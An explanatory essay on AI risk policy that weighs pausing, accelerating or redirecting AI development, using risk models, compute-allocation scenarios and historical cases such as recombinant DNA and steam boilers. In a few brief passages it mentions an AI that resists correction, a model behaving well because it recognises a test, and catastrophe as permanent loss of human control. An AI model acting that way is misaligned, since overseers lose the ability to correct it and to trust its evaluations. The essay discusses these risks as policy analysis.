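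In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

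A vote would not settle everything, because people's interests differ. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so a majority in good health could vote for a delay that many of these people would not survive. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is evidence that old people value extra time, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to get it.

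The argument from lost lives also weakens if ordinary medicine can slow ageing. In one scenario with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause after building AGI is 1.3 years. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds before deployment, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or nearly 15 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

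### Standing still is also dangerous

A society that delays a technology stays exposed to war, pandemics and whatever else the technology might have prevented. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, modelled this risk in *Differential technological development: some early thinking*. It used the median estimate from participants at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 points from advanced AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safely developed AI would make the remaining danger negligible.

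On these assumptions, getting advanced AI five years sooner removes about 0.8 points of other risk. Hurrying would still be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI by more than about 16 per cent, from 5 points to about 5.8. If the inputs were reversed, with 14 points from AI and 5 from everything else, a rise of about 2 per cent in AI risk would cancel the benefit. GiveWell's model doesn't estimate how much hurrying would raise AI risk.

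Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general argument that doesn't rely on one invention ending all other dangers. Suppose the danger in any year depends on which technologies exist. There may be a dangerous period, such as the time after people can engineer pandemics but before they have good defences against them. If all of science goes twice as fast, including work on defences, people spend half as long in that period. At a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent over 20 years and about 4.9 per cent over 10. Stopping scientific progress during the dangerous period would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it continues for long enough.

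If *h*(*A*) is the yearly risk at technology level *A*, and *v* is the speed at which technology advances, the accumulated risk is

∫ *h*(*A*) / *v* d*A*.

Doubling *v* halves it, as long as *h* stays the same.

Wealth also matters in their model because as people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they will give up more of it for safety. Risk may therefore rise as technology advances and then fall as societies spend more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the hump-shaped curves economists have drawn for inequality and pollution. Faster growth can raise the risk in the next few years and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because the safer period arrives sooner.

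Passing quickly through a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if the speed itself adds little danger. If doubling the speed in the example also doubles the yearly risk, to 1 per cent, the total over 10 years is about 9.6 per cent, which is no improvement. If it quadruples the yearly risk, to 2 per cent, the total is about 18 per cent. The wealth effect depends on governments responding reasonably well to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise both limits, and say that acceleration typically increases risk only if it adds danger directly or if policy fails badly enough.

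For AI, the assumption about haste is doubtful. If a law takes three years to pass whatever the pace of research, doubling the pace doubles how far AI advances before the law applies. Some safety research can use better AI and speed up with it, but public debate and long-term trials can't speed up nearly as much. The result also concerns acceleration across all sectors, so it doesn't support speeding up the dangerous work alone, and it is compatible with slowing one dangerous line of research while everything else continues.

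### The probabilities are too unreliable to act on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would be suspicious of most of the numbers given so far. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers use past frequencies, but there is no record of AI causing extinctions. Physicists can derive some probabilities from well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of how AI would end humanity. The only remaining way is to rely on the judgement of forecasters.

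Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within a few years. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A good record on elections and wars is also weak evidence of skill at estimating rare disasters. Someone who says 1 per cent when the true chance is 0.1 per cent will look almost as accurate, for a very long time, as someone who gives the correct figure.

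Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify burdensome restrictions. Their alternative, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is mainly to build resilience and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever form it takes. Ways to reduce uncertainty include funding research on risks and requiring companies to report failures. Most of these measures are worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 or 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and make society more fragile if one of them failed.

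But going ahead also rests on an estimate of the danger, so it is not a safe default when the probability is unknown. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold for restraint calculated earlier was a 9 per cent chance of danger. A government that allows the technology on those terms is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it refuses to state a number.

Resilience also works only if people can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor defend relying on it by arguing that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, giving people time to notice problems and adapt. This claim has better historical support than an estimate of the probability of extinction, since electricity and computers both took decades to change how most firms worked. But it is still a forecast that depends on AI resembling those technologies. A plan to recover afterwards will do little to reassure someone who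 expects a sudden and permanent loss of control.

Disagreement among forecasters matters only for some decisions. Estimates of 3 and 0.4 per cent would both justify restraint if it is worthwhile above a 0.1 per cent chance of danger, and neither would if the threshold is 10 per cent. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the two groups' estimates lead to opposite decisions, and research that brought them closer together would be valuable. If the next step is irreversible, there can be reason to delay it while the research goes on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restraint, but their advice to reduce uncertainty can support it for such decisions.

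### Someone else will build it

Even a justified pause could backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, such as pushing AI work into military programmes or turning a temporary measure into a permanent ban, but he does not estimate how likely they are. Two of the most common worries are that work will move to other places or less careful developers, and that a pause will end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

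There is some evidence that research moves elsewhere when one country restricts it. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the decline came in about the first two years, and output then recovered thanks to researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners. In a more alarming case, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme.

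Other restrictions have held. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries then banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born since. After He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and laboratories elsewhere did not rush to copy him. But no company or government risked falling far behind by not cloning humans. AI offers large commercial and military rewards, so in that respect it is closer to stem cells and weapons.

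AI is easier to monitor than either, at least at the largest scale, because training the most advanced systems takes huge data centres and specialised chips. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that each side's biggest AI centres were idle. Such an agreement would be harder to enforce if developers learned to train dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

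Stopping can be worthwhile even if the work moves elsewhere. If the leading developer stops and its nearest rival is a year behind, the world may gain a year. Suppose that the first launch settles the outcome, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the leader launches and 15 per cent if a less careful rival does. The leader then lowers the total risk by stopping for good if the chance that the rival goes ahead is below two in three. The argument against stopping alone is strongest when there are several determined rivals, because the chance that one of them goes ahead could easily be higher than that.

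There is less evidence about whether pauses lead to sudden jumps later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but their weapons designers kept working. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, its rapid series of tests included the largest bomb ever detonated, at about 50 megatons. This shows that a pause can end in a burst of testing if preparation continues. In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and moved their testing underground, where it caused much less fallout.

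An AI pause could end in a similar burst of progress if chips and better algorithms accumulated while it lasted. Bostrom worries that such a burst would be riskier than steady progress, and that society would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems first. The size of the burst would depend on what the pause covered. Developers learn partly by running large experiments, so banning those would also slow some algorithmic progress. Governments could also reduce the burst by limiting the supply of chips or lifting the ban in stages. Nobody has seen a long international pause on AI end, so any estimate of the burst's size is a guess.

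The displacement argument is a much stronger objection to a long pause by one country than to a short pause or a joint one. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer but gives other countries time to overtake. An international ban with good verification deals best with displacement, but Bostrom fears that it could become permanent or require oppressive enforcement.

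### Is faster science worth its added risk?

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy tries to weigh the benefits of science against the dangers it creates. He estimates the benefits from how much science has raised incomes and improved health in the past. For the dangers, he concentrates on biology, where new knowledge might help people engineer pandemics that are deadlier and more frequent than natural ones. He takes his forecasts of these pandemics from the same 2022 tournament.

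Matt Clancy's "The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk" finds that the expected returns to science are strongly positive, even after subtracting deaths from engineered pandemics, if the possibility that civilisation ends is left out. If that possibility is included, the answer depends on how much value he places on the distant future and whose forecast he uses. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1 per cent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.01 per cent.

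A rough calculation shows how these two choices interact. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one year of scientific progress is worth a quarter of a year of the world's present welfare. Suppose also that pausing science for a year would avoid one year of the extinction risk. The pause breaks even when

yearly risk × value of the future = 0.25,

with the value of the future measured in years of present welfare. Spread over the rest of the century, the experts' forecast is about 0.013 per cent a year. Pausing is then better if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth more than about 200,000 years.

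Under either forecast, someone who mainly cares about people alive today should want science to continue, because even 2,000 years is far longer than those people will live without radical life extension, while someone who hopes that humanity will last for millions of years could favour a pause. But this calculation assumes that all of science speeds up or slows down together. Most of the benefits of science come from work unrelated to making pathogens more dangerous, so a funder who could slow only the dangerous work would give up far less than a quarter of a year.

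## Redirecting research: protective work before dangerous work

A funder can slow only the dangerous work and speed up work that would protect people from it. Bostrom (2002) called this combination differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. The aim it describes is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

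Bostrom proposed putting protective work first because he doubted that bans would hold. He thought someone would probably develop a technology with large commercial potential whatever the law said. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but one violation could be fatal if the banned product is a machine that copies itself in the wild. But people have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Nielsen thinks this argument is too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still useful.

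Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues that the order of inventions could matter even if people eventually invent every important technology they can. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year *D* and the protection against it in a later year *P*. If the risk in each unprotected year is a small number *q*, the accumulated risk is about

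*q* × (*P* − *D*).

When protective work can start before the danger exists, finishing it a year earlier shortens the gap between danger and protection as much as delaying the danger by a year. But some protective work, including part of AI safety research, can't start until the danger exists, because researchers need something to study. If that work always takes five years, delaying the danger leaves the gap at five years, and only faster protective work can shorten it.

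Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They start from a specific risk, look for ways technologies affect one another, and ask whether changing the technologies' relative timing would reduce that risk. They intend this method to generate policy options, which officials still have to weigh against their other priorities. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the approach under a new name.

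### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks, took years to adopt them properly and may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros. He concludes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them after a design and the organisation around it have settled.

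Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing the technology itself. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are developing methods that would resist one. This is one of the best cases for the defensive approach because cryptographers know what the threat is before it arrives, and the new methods counter it directly.

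Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs in refrigerators. Manufacturers had earlier adopted CFCs as a substitute for ammonia. Nielsen counts that switch as a case in which the market reduced a risk to consumers, but CFCs turned out to endanger the ozone layer.

### Solving theoretical problems first

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to ideas. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing ideas that reduce risk over ideas that increase it. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, they wrote that a good outcome from superintelligence seems to depend on solving certain problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth choosing) before anyone creates it.

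The argument is strongest where the builders can't avoid committing to an answer. A machine that pursues goals will rank outcomes in some way, whether or not its designers know what a good ranking would be. If the machine then resists correction, a better theory a year later may not help.

But a theory is harder to schedule than a vaccine, because philosophers have argued for centuries about what is valuable and no laboratory test can show when they have finished. Requiring them to finish first could become an indefinite ban on building the machine. Funders can reduce this problem by specifying narrower questions, such as whether a system that expects its goals to change will try to prevent the change.

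Convergence Analysis extends the principle again, to political and social changes such as the spread of democracy, but doesn't claim to know which of these changes reduce risk. It also warns that reducing risk in line with the principle can do more harm than good, for example by delaying a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives.

### Can anyone foresee the effects?

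The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and the historical cases in co-author Sandberg's chapter support about that much confidence.

In October 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that no weapon had been banned before its use in battle since exploding bullets in 1868. This was a fairly easy case, because blinding people was the weapon's whole purpose and few armies seem to have wanted it. Some armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get round the protocol.

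Soviet military censors checked research for military uses, but they missed one of the most important of the period, stealth aircraft. In the 1960s the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how to make surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors told him that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

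Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to foresee if they follow from a defining feature of the technology, if the technology improves in small steps, or if it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. They couldn't foresee danger in the same way from a theory of how radar waves scatter.

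### Can anyone change the timing?

Solar power is a successful case of speeding up a substitute technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the price by nearly 90 per cent. Lower prices also increase sales, which lowers prices further, so early spending on panels that were too expensive to compete probably made solar power cheap sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings also sped up technologies, likely by a decade or more in Sandberg's judgement, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race, and few protective projects can expect such funding.

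Attempts to slow a technology have a worse record. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption, because it worried about criminals and national security. The controls largely failed, since the code was easy to copy and online commerce was growing. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one authority decides. Encryption met none of these conditions. The most advanced AI needs large facilities, but many people want it.

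Protective work has an advantage over restraint because it can go ahead with one willing funder, while restraint requires every laboratory to hold back. Suppose 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. If 20 funders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising a good protective project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 64 per cent. Real funders follow the same fashions, so their chances are not independent, but a good proposal can be rejected many times and still be funded. Researchers also accept new money more readily than cuts.

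Some protective work happens without any special effort. After early crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers would not fly in dangerous ones. Nielsen argues that markets are good at safety when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk, but much worse when the harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Public and charitable money is therefore more useful for pandemic defences than for seat belts.

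### When protective work is also dangerous

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably say which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles may make a country more willing to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with advanced AI, but it might also let companies or governments influence what they think. An attacker could use a vaccine to immunise his own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether such a technology is protective, but disagree about the answer.

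Bostrom's original proposal, in 2002, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, mainly because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders how much such labels depend on which danger people happen to be discussing. He also thinks it plausible that some AI safety research has sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

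He still accepts some clear cases among existing technologies, including flame-retardant building materials. Asbestos was one of those too.

This objection rules out sorting technologies permanently into protective and dangerous lists, but it is a weaker argument against comparing particular projects. Better screening of DNA orders may be open to some misuse, but the harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of making it harder to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance often agree about what would make it safer. He thinks the principle works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects depend on too many other inventions and decisions to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, so AI safety research needs more checking than quantum-safe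 encryption does. Nielsen recommends regular, independent reviews of whether a line of work is still protective.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

In AI, the main resource to redirect is compute, the chips and running time used to train and run models. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. A year later Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

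The 2026 proposals would combine such spending with slower progress. The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the models that developers may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. The minimum for customers would give developers another use for chips they were no longer allowed to use to make models more capable, but it would work only if customers could use that much more computing power.

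Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that his plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to Gan's summary of the essay, developers should use the time they gain from slowing down to do safety research.

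### Who should give up the compute?

More compute for safety research has to come from either serving customers or capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Gan compares these two sources in a model of a single regulated developer. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate coding and an AI that outperforms top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

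The danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state risk at the current level of capability, *k* is the step risk for each unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to *S* halves all later danger. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is

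1 − e^(−*H*).

Gan sets this probability to 75 per cent at full speed. Half the danger is state risk, and three-quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability gains. By the paper's formulas, the developer gets through that second half in about the last three months, because better models speed up research.

If the compute comes from customers, they get less service, but the developer reaches each level of capability on the original date. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. This adds state risk and makes customers wait longer for better models, but it gives safety researchers more time. Customers may also wait longer for more compute, because the half that capability research was using becomes free only when the period ends.

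Gan lets customers lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the service they would have had during the period, and lets no milestone slip by more than 12 months, since a rival might catch up. If customers pay the whole cost at a constant rate, their share of compute falls to 35.2 per cent and the safety share rises to 14.8 per cent. Starting from that split, taking a little more from capability research removes 25 per cent more danger than taking the same amount from customers. Whether it is worth the cost depends on what happens to the freed compute at the end:

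| After the period ends | Danger removed per unit of lost service if customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If *i* is the customers' share now and *c* is their share after the period ends, capability research is the cheaper source when

√(*c*/*i*) − 1 < 0.343.

The left side is the proportional jump in the value of service when the period ends. If the jump is large, delaying it loses a lot of value. With *i* at 35.2 per cent, the resources for protective work should come from capability research if *c* is below 63.5 per cent, and from customer service if *c* is above that.

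With the constant split, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51 per cent for the same loss of service. In this plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops to 5 per cent halfway through the gains in capability, around month 15. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there is less compute to give up. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent.

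The developer achieves these reductions without slowing capability research. At this budget, cutting capability research as well improves the best result by less than one percentage point, which counts against the pacing proposals only if customers can't be asked to give up much. With a service budget six times as large, taking compute from customers alone lowers the risk to 30 per cent. Cutting capability research too lowers it to 21 per cent if customers can use all the freed compute, and to 14.5 per cent if they can use none of it.

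### How much depends on the inputs

All these percentages follow from assumed inputs, and Gan presents them as a conditional scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the starting split of compute is an assumption.

The size of the reductions depends most on how productive safety research is. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a regime that requires safety cases, and Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a pause. At this productivity, one year of safety research at the original 5 per cent share removes about 64 per cent of all later danger. In Bostrom's scenario with a burst of safety progress after artificial general intelligence (AGI), safety research advances at a comparable rate for only about four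 months. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

It is even less certain which activity should give up compute. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, it should be the one to give some up, regardless of what happens to the freed chips. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should give up compute there. But that 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

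The value of service matters just as much. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the computing power customers receive, adjusted for the quality of the models. If it grew with the fourth root, capability research should give up the computing power in both rows of the table. If it grew with the three-quarters power, customers should give it up in both. Nobody has measured the growth well enough to choose among these three rates.

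Whether to do safety research early also depends on how people value service over time. In the model, each unit of service has the same weight at every date, and the danger ends with the period. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, by contrast, safety spending tends to rise over time as people get richer.

Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped with the algebra, the simulation code and the editing, and takes responsibility for the checked result. Readers can recompute the 58 per cent figure from the published formulas. The 51 per cent figure came from a computer search over possible plans, and Gan does not claim that the search found the best plan.

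### When safety research also advances capability

A regulator may have to decide how to split compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 assumptions about safety research, some of which include a capability spillover, meaning that safety work also makes models more capable. Gan measures the harm from deciding without this knowledge as regret, the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what a regulator who knew the truth could have achieved with a constant split.

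Without spillover, the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points at the 11.5 per cent budget, but with spillover it reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute. Knowing beforehand whether there is spillover would remove all of that regret, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

The difference arises from spillover. If safety work also speeds up capability, customers get better models sooner and lose less service than the regulator expected. The regulator could then have ordered more safety research without exceeding the expected loss, and the regret comes from not having done so. Nielsen worries about a different problem, that safety research will bring dangerous systems sooner.

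A plan with a small regret can also carry an enormous risk, because regret only measures how much worse the plan is than the best available alternative. If safety research is unproductive, yields results that work less well on stronger models, and also advances capability, the fixed plan leaves a 98 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Spillover, which varies between research areas, also makes it hard to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A developer could meet its quota with work it would have done anyway to improve its products. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research. Anthropic has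 estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate covers a single week and relies on staff's best-effort labels.

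## Proceeding in stages while the questions stay open

Engineers usually keep building while researchers work on protections and open questions. Defenders of this practice think people learn what a technology does mainly by making and using it. They see an open question as a reason to take the next step carefully rather than delay it.

### Steam engines and alchemy

The history of steam power supports proceeding before the basic science is settled. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot was trying to explain existing engines when he published his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824. Thermodynamics, the general science of heat and work, took shape only around 1850.

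Computer scientists argued in December 2017 about whether AI should develop in the same order. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in a prize speech at one of the field's main conferences that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had advanced metalworking, dyes and glass. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he did not want it in health care or in systems that influence public debate. One of his examples was a model that stopped working after an engineer changed how some software rounded numbers. Another was batch normalisation, a popular way to speed up training, which researchers explained with a theory nobody had properly tested. Santurkar and colleagues tested it the following year, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, and found that the technique worked for some other reason.

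Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that telescopes came before the theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also said the demand for theory had led most researchers to neglect neural networks, the method behind today's AI, for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

LeCun was right about the order of events, but his examples are all technologies that turned out well, and they leave out the harm done while people were learning. Boilers on American steamboats exploded so often in the early nineteenth century that the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why. One popular theory was that an overheated boiler broke water down into explosive hydrogen, but the institute's experiments in the 1830s did not support it. Congress passed a weak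 safety law in 1838 and a stronger one, with regular inspections, in 1852. Even so, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and more than a thousand people died.

Rahimi wanted more simple experiments that would show why a method works, much like what the Franklin Institute did for boilers, but he never asked anyone to stop building.

### Failures that people can learn from

Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because each one killed only people nearby, nobody could overlook it, and the wreckage often showed where the metal had given way. Failures in other technologies lack at least one of these features. If a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it. Asbestos workers fell ill decades after they breathed the dust. When an AI model behaves well because it recognises a test, its developers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

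Suppose a dangerous technology would cause a loss of 100 if everyone used it, and its developer releases it in three stages. Stopping after the first stage limits the total loss to 1, and stopping after the second limits it to 10. If each of these stages has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger in time, the expected loss is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 10) + (0.25 × 100) = 28.

If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2.8. If the danger never shows before full release, the loss is 100, the same as if the developer had skipped the early stages. The loss is also 100 if the first failure is total. The economic models in which people learn about AI by using it apply to the cases in between.

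The size of the next step matters too. If 300 trials produce no failure, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. But at a rate of 1 per cent, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. A small trial without failures therefore justifies a somewhat larger one, but not a vast one, unless that many failures would be acceptable.

### Recombinant DNA

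In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They admitted that they were acting on possible dangers and had few data on real ones. Laboratories seem to have complied.

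About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to restart research. They could not yet measure the risks, so they estimated them and matched the precautions to the estimates. Experiments that looked harmless needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and special equipment. They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

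In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into rules for the laboratories it funded. The rules combined four levels of physical containment with biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In a strain of the middle biological grade, no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the added DNA in the wild. A laboratory could use more of one kind of containment to make up for less of the other. Work with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either the strictest physical containment and a middle-grade strain, or slightly less strict physical containment and a strain that had also been shown to be weak in tests on animals or people.

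Meanwhile, other researchers tried to measure the risk. In 1975 two British microbiologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, reported that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, usually survived only a few days in the human gut. Infectious-disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. An NIH team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test and published its results in 1979. The team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice at tiny doses, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some other constructions, with two copies joined together, did, but far less efficiently than the virus.

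Basic biology helped as well. In 1977 researchers discovered that many animal genes contain extra DNA that cells must cut out of the gene's working copy. Bacteria can't do this, so an animal gene is unlikely to work by accident inside a bacterium. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments required little more than ordinary good practice.

Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is the best historical case for working in stages. Researchers chose some of the experiments because the results would change the rules, and they did. The general deferral lasted only about seven months. No known epidemic has come from this research, but that doesn't show the caution was necessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the deferral, soon decided that the danger had been imaginary.

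Critics objected that the scientists at Asilomar were setting the rules for their own research. Most people there wanted to do the experiments or worked with others who did, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Containment protects people against accidents, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm. The Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

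The historian Susan Wright raised a different objection in *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986), arguing that scientists had presented the agreement at Falmouth as broader than it was. The specialists had agreed about the risk of epidemics from K-12, but not about every danger to laboratory workers or about other bacteria. Wright also stressed the pressure from researchers and companies that wanted the work to proceed. The experiments on K-12 were good evidence about that strain, but using them to relax rules on other bacteria needed a further argument.

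In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents reviewed it. After months of testimony, the panel let the research proceed with some extra safeguards. The residents, who had no experiments of their own awaiting approval, reached roughly the same conclusion as the scientists.

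### Thresholds and safety cases

AI companies now match precautions to estimated danger in a similar way, by setting capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main ones. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by making cyberattacks easier, and OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of severe danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

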